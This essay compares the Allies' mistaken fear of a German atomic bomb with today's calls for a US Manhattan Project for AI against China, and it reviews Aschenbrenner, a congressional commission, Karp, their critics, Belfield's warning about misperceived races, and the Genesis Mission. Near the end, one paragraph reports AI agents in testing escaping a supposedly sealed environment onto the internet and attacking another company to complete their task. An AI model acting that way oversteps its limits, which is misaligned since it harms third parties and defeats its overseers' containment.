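# The German Atomic Bomb That Was Never Built and the Argument over a US–China AI Race

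## Germany's uranium work and the Allied fear of it

The Manhattan Project was the American program that, with British help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The scientists who first pressed for it, several of them refugees from Nazi rule, feared that Adolf Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany kept physicists working on uranium throughout the war but never set up a program to build a bomb. American investigators confirmed this only as the Allied armies advanced across Europe in 1944 and 1945, when most of the Manhattan Project's work was done.

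This history comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because some Americans want their government to answer China with a crash program like the one that built the bomb. They want it to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Opponents cite the same history as a warning that the United States could again hurry to beat a rival that is not hurrying. The philosopher Toby Ord has a more general reason for interest. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he points out that the bomb's makers knew from the start how much it would matter, and that all five major powers of the war tried to build one, so their efforts can be compared. He also warns of differences. The new technologies are not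 weapons, the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote, and companies may do much of what governments did in the 1940s.

People in this debate use the word "race" for several different situations. In a race, each side speeds up a technology because it believes the other is trying to get it first. A sprint is a crash program with very large funding, and a country can sprint even when there is no race. If it sprints against a rival that is not sprinting or is far behind, it is in a misperceived race.

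### Why a bomb needed factories

In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of an atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A uranium bomb needs nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. A bomb can instead use plutonium, which forms inside a working nuclear reactor. Chemists must then extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel. Both methods require industrial facilities far beyond the scale of a laboratory.

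### From Berlin to the White House, 1938–1941

Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, dates the discovery of fission by the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin to 19 December 1938. They published in the first week of January. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, in exile in Sweden, worked out the physics with her nephew Otto Frisch over the New Year. Physicists in many countries soon saw that a bomb might follow.

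In April 1939 a French team published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. One week later, on 29 April, a group of German scholars met under the Ministry of Education to found what became known as the Uranium Club, according to the historian Serhii Plokhy in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. When war broke out in September, the German army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, took over the project and called up the physicists it wanted, including Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate who soon became the project's intellectual leader. Kant writes that the scientists understood the work might lead to a bomb, but that the army had not set up a program specifically to build one.

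Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist living in the United States, had thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933 and had worried about its military use ever since. He and Albert Einstein prepared a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Its evidence about Germany was thin. Einstein (1939) told the president that, as he understood it, Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He suggested this might be because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a high German official, worked at a Berlin institute where "some of the American work on uranium is now being repeated." Einstein was right to suspect German interest, since the Uranium Club already existed and von Weizsäcker soon joined its work. But neither the halted sales nor the Berlin research could show how large the German effort was or would become.

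The letter reached Roosevelt in October. He replied on the 19th that he had set up a committee to study uranium. According to the US Department of Energy's official history (2010), he did so because he believed the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such bombs.

The committee then achieved little. Ord describes it as badly run and poorly funded, and he puts total American spending at $15 million over the three years before the project became a major commitment. Much of the impetus came from Britain, where Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees, wrote a short memorandum in March 1940 explaining how a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 could work. A British committee code-named MAUD followed up their idea and reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

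Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* recounts that Roosevelt told him to go as fast as possible, to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, and not to start production without coming back to him. Roosevelt had not yet approved production, though short histories often date his approval of the bomb to this meeting. On 19 January 1942, with the United States now at war, he returned Bush's follow-up report with a handwritten "OK".

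### The decisions of 1942

By the end of 1941 the German campaign in Russia was in trouble, and the authorities in Berlin ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. Army Ordnance reviewed the uranium project at a conference in February 1942. According to Kant, its leaders concluded that Germany would not have an atomic bomb during the war, and the army gave up its commitment to the project.

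The final decision came after a second meeting, on 4 June, when Heisenberg and others spoke to Albert Speer, the new minister of armaments. They told him that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources at hand, according to GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes Speer's later recollection that it would take at least two years, even with the fullest support. The Reich Research Council, a largely civilian body, took over the project, whose goal became a working reactor.

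Historical accounts attribute the decision against the bomb to the army's weapons office in the winter and to Speer in June, both of whom relied on what the physicists told them. Some people who cite the episode today instead credit Hitler personally. The Atomic Heritage Foundation reports that Speer was reluctant even to raise the bomb with Hitler without clear results to show, and that Hitler cared far more about the V-2, a long-range rocket. Hitler's preferences surely affected what his officials thought worth proposing, but that is different from considering an atomic bomb and rejecting it himself.

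The June meeting did not end the research either, though GHDI describes the project as "scrapped" at that point. *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a 2024 book by the historian Mark Walker, describes physicists who promised no weapon but stressed how powerful one would be, and a decision by Speer to support the research generously. The physicist Klaus Gottstein writes of support for "a small reactor project". The two descriptions can be reconciled because experiments of this size did not need much money.

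The American program expanded in the same months. On 22 June 1942, less than three weeks after the meeting with Speer, the physicist Arthur Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bomb was due. Roosevelt brought in the Army Corps of Engineers that summer, and General Leslie Groves took charge in September. On 28 December the president approved full-scale plants, the start of an investment that eventually passed $2 billion. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* describes even this approval as one step in a series and concludes that no single decision created the project. Bush forecast at the time that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, but he and his colleagues could not be sure that this would be soon enough to overtake Germany.

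From the summer of 1942, the United States was in a misperceived race. The label fits the earlier years less well, because until then both countries had research programs and were roughly level. Heisenberg's group in Leipzig measured a net gain of neutrons in a test reactor in about May 1942, and Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago did so a month or two later. Each side also feared the other's work. Plokhy describes Heisenberg worrying in the autumn of 1941 that the Americans, with their larger economy, would get the bomb first and might drop it on Germany. According to Walker's book, German scientists warned officials in 1942 that the Americans were apparently working on a bomb, but the officials still ordered no bomb program.

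### A research program and a production program

A research program tests whether something can work, while a production program builds the plants to make it in quantity, usually before all the questions are answered, and costs orders of magnitude more. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) compared the German and American efforts in detail and used Manhattan Project records to judge what Germany could have done. The table combines their figures with Kant's count of German scientists and an estimate of the number of American scientists that Ord reports.

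| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about 10 million marks | about $2 billion |
| Scientists | about 70 to 100 | 6,000 to 10,000 |
| Peak workforce, all trades | no comparable figure | about 125,000 (mid-1944) |
| Uranium metal | about 13,700 kg made in the whole war | about 100,000 kg in a single pilot reactor |
| First self-sustaining chain reaction | never | December 1942 |

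At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, the German budget was $4 million, or 1/500 of the American budget. This comparison overstates the difference in national effort because Germany's economy was smaller. Popp and colleagues estimate that spending two billion marks was about as great a burden for Germany as spending two billion dollars was for the United States, which makes the ratio closer to 200 to 1. The electricity for one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost nearly $8 million, at least as much as the whole German program.

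The staff figures require more caution because the German number covers only scientists and leaves out industrial labor, some of it forced. The New York Review of Books reports that the project used large numbers of slave laborers when it suited the people in charge. Even so, Germany had nothing comparable to Oak Ridge or to Hanford, the American plutonium production site in Washington State, where a construction camp alone housed 45,000 people in July 1944.

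Despite its size, the Manhattan Project did not strain the American economy. Ord estimates that spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and that the total equalled nine days of American war spending. About two thirds of the money went to building facilities, and only about 8% went to all the scientific work.

Germany was also capable of a crash program, and it used one to build the V-2 rocket. The program cost about two billion marks and used some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced laborers, a third of whom died. Popp and colleagues write that Speer started it only after the June 1942 meeting convinced him that pursuing a bomb was futile.

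Historians still disagree about whether to call the uranium work an attempt to build a bomb. Popp and colleagues argue that a German bomb program "was never started" and so did not fail. Walker, as they quote him, says that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. In his view, the state never made the industrial effort, but the scientists did all they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues sharply reject his claim about the scientists. Kant mentions one small group with some real ambition to build a bomb, in Manfred von Ardenne's private laboratory, which the postal ministry backed, but he judges its results slight. Historians agree that Germany did not attempt the industrial effort a bomb required, which is the point that matters most for the comparison with AI.

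### The end of the war

In 1943 the United States set up a mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies into Europe and find out what Germany had done. British intelligence doubted the German program by the end of that year, but Groves wanted firmer proof. In late November 1944 the scientific head of Alsos, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from documents, laboratories and interviews that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. The mission collected some 400 secret reports and, according to Popp and colleagues, found no trace of even a preliminary stage of bomb development.

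Heisenberg's group was still trying to get a reactor to run when it carried out its last experiment in February 1945, in a rock cellar in the village of Haigerloch in southern Germany. The experiment came very close to a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi had achieved more than two years earlier. In April the Alsos mission captured the leading German nuclear scientists, and in May Germany surrendered.

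The Manhattan Project continued with Japan as the only remaining enemy. Some of the scientists who had urged the project on came to regret their part. The project tested its first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. Japan also had a nuclear project, which Ord estimates had about 100 researchers.

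Ten German scientists learned of the bombing of Hiroshima at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence was holding them and secretly recording their conversations. "I don't believe a word of the whole thing," Heisenberg said. Two days later the group wrote a memorandum on its work. They wrote that by the end of 1941 they had known nuclear energy could drive machinery, but a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany, so they had concentrated on an engine.

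## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

Americans who want a Manhattan Project for AI mostly cite the American bomb program, in which a government that had been slow to listen to its scientists finally spent what the work required and had a new kind of weapon within three years. Their documents mention Germany, if at all, as the threat that justified the effort. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to organize and guard such a program, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner brought it to a wide audience with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essays in June 2024. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress formally recommended the idea.

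### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In the essay *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running the effort to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading AI companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government and the large cloud computing firms, but he does not expect outright nationalization. He would also keep Congress informed, unlike Roosevelt, and have the Senate confirm the key officials.

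The sums are far larger than those spent on the Manhattan Project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's calculation that spending at the project's peak share of GDP, which the Apollo moon program later matched, would be about $100 billion a year today.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, since he thinks the government will take over whether or not anyone likes it. But he also calls the Project "the only sane" option, so it is fair to count him as an advocate. He argues that private companies cannot protect a trained model from a determined state, because the model is a file of numbers that a spy could copy. He also argues that a chief executive should not command what would amount to the most powerful weapon in the world. Finally, he says competing companies will find it hard to slow down when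 safety requires it, whereas a single project with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety.

Aschenbrenner describes 1939–1941 as a period of official delay. Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research funding, and Szilárd believed that the authorities had delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to be just as slow to act on AI, until a frightening demonstration of its abilities changes attitudes there.

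He names the Chinese Communist Party as the rival but does not claim that it is already racing. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, he writes that the party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning it has not grasped how much AGI would matter. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he rates the best Chinese models of the time as no better than those of second-tier American companies. He worries about what China could do once its leaders "wake up". It could build data centers and power plants faster than the United States, having added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire American system has. It could also steal the algorithms from poorly guarded laboratories. He concludes that Americans should "operate under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort."

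He assumes the worst case and plans as if the rival has the greatest capability and the most hostile intention that the evidence allows. The scientists who feared Germany reasoned much the same way, although they knew that German physicists were already studying uranium and that Germany was at war with Britain.

### Whether secrecy stopped the German project

Aschenbrenner also argues that Germany could have been a dangerous competitor and that American secrecy helped prevent this. The lesson he draws from the German program is nearly the opposite of the warning about misperceived races.

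His example concerns the moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. Graphite and heavy water were both candidates. In the autumn of 1940, Fermi's measurements showed that graphite could work. Szilárd urged him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early in 1941, the physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement in Heidelberg and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no published American figure to compare with his, so they chose heavy water. Aschenbrenner calls this a wrong path that "ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort."

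The episode does show how one unpublished number can matter to a rival, but it does much less to explain why Germany had no bomb. Heisenberg's group, which used heavy water, was still about as far along as Fermi's when German officials decided against a bomb because it would take too long. A correct figure for graphite might have given Germany a working reactor, but not the plants to turn reactor fuel into bombs, and the choice of moderator did not affect the separation of uranium-235.

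In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Alex Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, asks the broader question of whether secrecy kept the Germans from learning of the Allied program at all. He warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that secrecy worked, since German officials might have had very little information, or might have had some and not believed it. The same caution applies to Aschenbrenner's inference. Even if Aschenbrenner is right about graphite, the lesson supports guarding the results of American research but does not by itself support a crash program. He thinks the two go together because only the government could provide the security he wants.

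### The Commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that Congress created to study the relationship between the two countries. In November 2024, it recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in the technology chapter of its annual report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commissioners defined AGI as AI that would surpass the best human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people in the field call superintelligence.

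The commissioners proposed two measures. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and would provide the money. The secretary of defense would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation doesn't specify a budget or call for a secret laboratory or a merger of companies. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the government would contract with AI companies and the executive branch would settle the details. Despite its name, then, the program would resemble ordinary defense procurement on a large scale more than Los Alamos.

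The chapter has a good deal of evidence about Chinese AI, and most of it describes a country trying to catch up:

- The United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. One estimate put Chinese firms about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors.
- Engineers and industry insiders whom the New York Times interviewed in early 2024 put Chinese companies at least a year behind in generative AI. Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said at least two years.
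- About 50 Chinese companies were developing models. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, complained that there were too many and that they wasted computing power.
- Censors required companies to test their models on tens of thousands of questions, which the commissioners thought might hold the technology back.

In 2017, the Chinese government adopted a plan to make the country a leader in AI by 2030, and the commissioners write that Beijing hopes to "leapfrog" the United States militarily. By June 2024, some analysts thought that two Chinese models had matched GPT-4, then more than a year old, on certain measures. This evidence supports the claim that China wants to be strong in AI, but it does not show that China had a program to build AGI, and the commissioners did not describe one. Critics soon pointed out that the nearly 800-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends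 that the United States race to build it.

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, went further than the report when he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Others who study China disagree. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across industry and government services.

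### Karp and the letter of 1939

When Helberg made that remark, he was also an adviser to Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and intelligence agencies. Karp had drawn his own comparison between AI and the atomic bomb in a July 2023 New York Times essay, "Our Oppenheimer Moment". His model was the letter of August 1939, in which Einstein and Szilárd told the president that a powerful weapon was becoming possible and asked him to act quickly and keep in permanent contact with the physicists. Karp wrote that AI now requires equally swift action. He criticized engineers who refuse to work on weapons and warned that America's adversaries would not stop to debate whether to build them.

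Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska proposed a new Manhattan Project in their 2025 book, *The Technological Republic*. Their goal is narrower than building AGI. They want the United States and its allies to keep exclusive control of the most advanced battlefield AI, such as targeting systems and drone swarms.

The letter supports only part of Karp's case. Einstein and Szilárd were right about the technology and right to tell the president early, but their evidence about Germany was thin. Karp can reply that nobody in 1939 could have known how little Germany would do, and that a president who waited for proof might have waited too long. That is a reasonable defense of the letter, which asked for watchfulness, some money for experiments and a supply of uranium, but a less obvious defense of a crash program.

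### The argument they share

The three proposals differ in their goals and in how much control they give the government, but they rest on the same reasoning:

1. The technology is decisive, so a country that has it will dominate one that does not.
2. The rival will get it.
3. It would be intolerable for the rival to have it first.
4. Therefore the United States should sprint.

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest defense of the first premise. He compares the effect of superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000, a result he attributes to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He argues that if billions of automated researchers could compress decades of weapons development into a few years, a lead of one to three years in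 superintelligence would give a similar advantage. Under the fastest scenarios, a lead of a few months might be enough. The comparison depends on how quickly designs could become working weapons, and he concedes that unknown frictions might slow this down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, policy circles in Washington adopted the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance.

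The third premise depends on who the rival is. For Roosevelt, the rival was Hitler. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could use automated police and surveillance to make his rule permanent, and he thinks the Chinese Communist Party's record gives little reason to trust it with that power.

The German case bears mainly on the second premise, which has two versions. Helberg claims that China is racing now, which evidence could refute. Aschenbrenner claims that China will race once it understands what is at stake, so evidence that it is not racing today does not count against him. But he expects the same advances that alarm Washington to alarm Beijing. An openly declared American sprint would be among the clearest signals Beijing could receive, so acting on the premise could help make it true.

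The second premise was false in the original case, and none of these advocates considers what that means for the argument. Aschenbrenner refers to a German "bomb project", the Commission invokes the Manhattan Project in its recommendation without mentioning Germany, and Karp draws on the 1939 letter's call for speed.

### Objections to the model

Even if all three premises are true, a sprint makes sense only if it works, and several critics doubt that a second Manhattan Project would. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known objection in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that such a project assumes rivals would let it succeed. A state that believed the first premise would see an American monopoly on superintelligence as a threat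 to its survival. It would almost certainly notice the project, because a computing complex of the necessary size cannot be hidden, and it would have strong reasons to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case with missiles.

The original project faced no such danger, because Germany knew little about it and could not have bombed Tennessee or Washington State. Aschenbrenner sees the same danger and writes that the data centers will need protection against sabotage "or outright attack" and that the incentives for first strikes will be tremendous. He treats this as a problem for the Project to solve, while Hendrycks and his co-authors treat it as a reason not to start one. They still support competing with China, including through American chip production and military use of AI. They expect the threat of mutual sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, to deter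 either side from an all-out bid for superintelligence. A weakness of this system is that each side would have to judge from outside when the other had gone too far.

Another objection is that AI may not suit a single secret program. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, suggests that AGI might become an input to thousands of products, like electricity. Governments keep most military technologies secret without controlling the whole industry behind them. The hard step in building the bomb was making the nuclear material, and a state could try to block a rival from doing this. It is less clear which step in building AI a government could block.

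Others accept the idea of a race but think the advocates have misread the history. Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, credit the bomb to decades of investment in basic science, openness among allies and the refugees who left Europe for America, rather than to a three-year mad dash. They think China is now following that example better than the United States is.

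In September 2026, an essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, examined the wider comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Only the president can order a nuclear launch, and voters, Congress and the military provide some check on him. The heads of AI companies decide on their own whether to release a powerful model, and they answer to investors. Aschenbrenner makes the same observation and concludes that the government must take charge of development, while the essay calls for oversight and regulation of every company involved.

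It also points out that nuclear states guard every warhead, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. The companies also cannot always contain models they have not released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment found a way onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task. Moving researchers to a guarded site would help against spies, but it would not solve this kind of problem.

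### What the US government has done

Officials in Washington have adopted the Manhattan Project comparison more than the proposed program itself. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department descends from the Manhattan Project, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. On 24 November of that year, President Donald Trump signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It declares that America is in a race for global dominance in AI and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

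The Genesis Mission has a different aim from the proposals of 2024, and AGI does not appear in the order establishing it. The mission is meant to connect the government's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, where researchers can train specialized models and use AI agents to design and run experiments in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The Department of Energy (2025) announced the goal of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

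| | Aschenbrenner's Project | The Commission's program | The Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence | AGI | AI for scientific research |
| Money | Trillions of dollars | Multiyear funding, no sum given | No sum given; depends on available appropriations |
| Who does the work | Merged companies in a government-led project | Companies under contract | Energy Department laboratories with companies and universities |
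| Secrecy | Vetted staff at a secure site | Not part of the recommendation | Security checks for users of a shared platform |
| Rival named | Chinese Communist Party | China | None |

The Genesis Mission order gave the Energy Department 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. A presidential order cannot appropriate money, and this one commits none to the mission, so the mission is not a crash program.

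Chinese readers still took it as a move against China. Li Yan directs an institute for technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-affiliated research organization in Beijing. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) writes that the order is clearly aimed at China although it names no country. He considers the comparison with the Manhattan Project little more than "a political rallying point", because the bomb project concentrated resources on a single breakthrough, whereas AI advances through continuous improvements in data, algorithms and computing power in many places at once. He also doubts that Washington can sustain the effort while it cuts federal research funding. Li has an interest in presenting American plans as futile, and he wrongly claims that the order acknowledges that American science lags behind China's. His article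 is better evidence of how the program looks from Beijing than of whether it will work.

Apart from the Genesis Mission, the US government has put more effort into slowing China than into building AGI. Export controls restrict Chinese access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the CHIPS and Science Act subsidizes their production in the United States.

As of October 2026, the government has not set up the program that the Commission recommended. Private companies build the most capable AI models, using private money on a scale that only a state could have managed in the 1940s. According to The New Atlantis, the yearly investment committed to the Stargate data center project alone was roughly equal, as a share of GDP, to the Manhattan Project's spending at its peak. The companies have not merged under federal direction either. After the AI developer Anthropic lost its Pentagon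 contract in a dispute over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Defense Department labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts found unlawful. Aschenbrenner's forecast has not yet failed, since he expected the Project to start between late 2026 and 2028.

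## The argument that a race can rest on a mistake

Haydn Belfield used the German program as a warning about AI two years before Aschenbrenner wrote his essays. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) addressed people who worry about the dangers of AI and might one day call for a sprint. Belfield, who then studied catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge, relied mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy in the late 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force. Belfield took a second case from the memoir, the "missile gap", which was the mistaken American belief of 1957–1961 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

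His argument has five steps:

1. Able and well-meaning people believed that they were racing a brutal regime to a decisive weapon.
2. The belief was false.
3. Their country would not have sprinted when it did without their advocacy and their work.
4. The main effect of the sprint was to bring a dangerous technology into the world earlier.
5. The same could happen with AGI.

In the last step of his argument, Belfield imagined AI experts deciding that a rival, most likely China, had a better than 10% chance of reaching AGI first. They would then press for a program that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, or about $84 billion a year by his estimate. If China was not racing, they would have sped up a technology that nobody yet knew how to make safe.

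He makes three recommendations. Before anyone advocates a sprint, he writes, "we should be highly confident that there is a rival sprint occurring." Signs of a rival sprint might include leading researchers ceasing to publish, unusual use of computing power and large government budgets. He also advises experts to be wary of secrecy, because it can hide a false belief from the people who could correct it. And he asks scientists not to give up their power too easily, since no government can build such a technology without them.

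A reader objected to the last recommendation, arguing that the bomb's scientists had used their power very effectively, but for a mistaken goal. Belfield replied that he was thinking of scientists' habits of joining a campaign because the sprint looks inevitable and of staying in a program they oppose or no longer see a reason for. In 1949, for example, several leading physicists strongly opposed building the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but went on working on it after the government overruled them.

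Belfield does not blame the scientists for fearing Germany. He calls them "arguably right, ex ante", meaning right given what they could have known at the time. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a shorter version of the argument published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022, goes further and calls them "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942.

This concession is hard to reconcile with the first recommendation. Nobody in the United States could have been highly confident in early 1942 that Germany was sprinting, so under Belfield's rule the scientists should have held back. His replies to readers suggest a weaker rule. He accepts that starting was defensible, but thinks better information in 1942 or 1943 would have been valuable, and he finds it striking that the work continued after such information arrived in 1944. One reader suggested that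 the lesson was to "keep checking that the race is still on". That version is easier to defend because it doesn't require anyone to gamble, on thin evidence, that Hitler wasn't sprinting for a bomb.

### Whether there was a race before 1942

The same reader asked whether the two countries had in fact been racing until 1942. Belfield agreed that they had "to some extent", but said that the race was not intense because neither side was spending much. He dates serious American funding to October 1941, but Roosevelt did not approve full-scale plants until December 1942. The later date supports Belfield's argument, because it means the United States committed nearly all the money after German officials had given up on a wartime bomb.

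The second premise is therefore true of the sprint but not of the alarm that led to it. Szilárd was right in 1939 that Germany was studying uranium, but Germany had not yet decided whether to build a bomb, so spies had no decision to report. From the summer of 1942 there was a decision to discover, and Belfield's warning is about the failure to discover it.

### What the scientists' advocacy changed

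Belfield supports his third premise by pointing to how little happened without pressure from scientists. The American uranium committee made little progress until British researchers intervened. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all investigated a bomb during the war, but none of them sprinted to build one. He says they saw that a bomb would consume huge amounts of money, labor and scarce materials and would probably arrive too late to matter. In his view, not sprinting was the natural outcome, so the American decision to sprint needs explaining.

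The comparison is weaker than it looks because the other four countries had smaller economies, and enemy armies or bombers threatened most of them at home. The United States could build the bomb for 0.4% of its GDP in the peak year. The other countries' inability to afford a bomb is weak evidence of what Americans would have done once they knew that one was feasible.

The evidence also fits some scientists better than others. The letter in Belfield's subtitle, "The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter", produced only the drifting committee. The British report of 1941 influenced Roosevelt much more. That report began with two other refugees, Frisch and Peierls, so it is still reasonable to say that the sprint depended on scientists who feared Germany.

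The fourth premise concerns time. Belfield thinks it plausible that the sprint brought nuclear weapons forward "by perhaps a decade", but he offers no calculation. He reasons that the expense would have been harder to justify after the war, and that the Soviet Union could test a bomb within four years of the war's end only because its spies had learned so much from the Manhattan Project.

The point about spies is a good reason to think the Soviet bomb would also have come later. The point about expense is less convincing, because the Apollo program took as large a share of GDP in peacetime, and Belfield's own second case is a peacetime sprint against the Soviet Union. An American government that had read the British report and come to fear Stalin might well have paid for a bomb in the late 1940s. If it had started in 1947 or 1948 and needed four or five years, the first test would have come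 between 1951 and 1953, a delay of six to eight years.

Belfield's most hopeful speculation is that international control of nuclear weapons would have had better prospects if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953. Stalin's distrust, along with a lack of American interest, helped to defeat the early proposals for control. A ten-year delay would have put the bomb safely past his death, but a delay of six or seven years would not.

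Even if the sprint saved a full decade, it may have had other effects too. One reader argued that without the bomb the Allies would have invaded Japan, with catastrophic loss of life. Another replied that this assumes the bombs caused the Japanese surrender, which is plausible but disputed.

### The missile gap and other false alarms

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American rockets failed in June and again in December. In November the Gaither Report, a secret study by outside experts for President Dwight Eisenhower, warned of a missile gap. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the idea. That month he claimed in an interview that his country had missile superiority (HISTORY, *Khrushchev dares US to a missile "shooting match"*, 2009). He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning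 out missiles "like sausages".

The forecasts peaked in the summer of 1958. According to Ellsberg, the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959 if Moscow made a crash effort, and thousands later in the decade. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to strike back.

Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND worked on this problem day and night, and believed they understood the danger better than Congress, the generals or even the president. Ellsberg and another young analyst did not join the institute's generous pension plan, because neither expected to live long enough to collect. Belfield writes that he had heard people who work on AI risk make the same remark about pensions.

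In 1961 a new intelligence estimate overturned the forecasts. As Ellsberg recalls, the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, and the United States had about forty. The Army and the Navy had doubted the missile gap for years, but their dissent had little influence.

The fear had some basis. The first successful Soviet test came fifteen months before the first American one, and Ellsberg thought the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the following years. American analysts were wrong about whether Soviet leaders would choose to build them. The fear of a German bomb rested on the same error, since Germany had the industry for a crash program but used it for the V-2.

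Belfield estimates that the scare brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years, because the Soviet build-up began about five years later. His own timeline makes this doubtful for development, since the United States was already working on long-range rockets when a test failed in June 1957, before the Soviet success and the Gaither Report. The scare more plausibly affected how many missiles the country built and how quickly it deployed them. Belfield notes that the United States did not slow down after learning the truth.

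Belfield adds two shorter examples. From 1954 to 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, while the United States enlarged its own fleet to more than 2,500. He reports that the Soviet Union had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built 93 in all, and that design flaws kept them from reaching the continental United States. These figures cover only one type of aircraft, so they may overstate the error.

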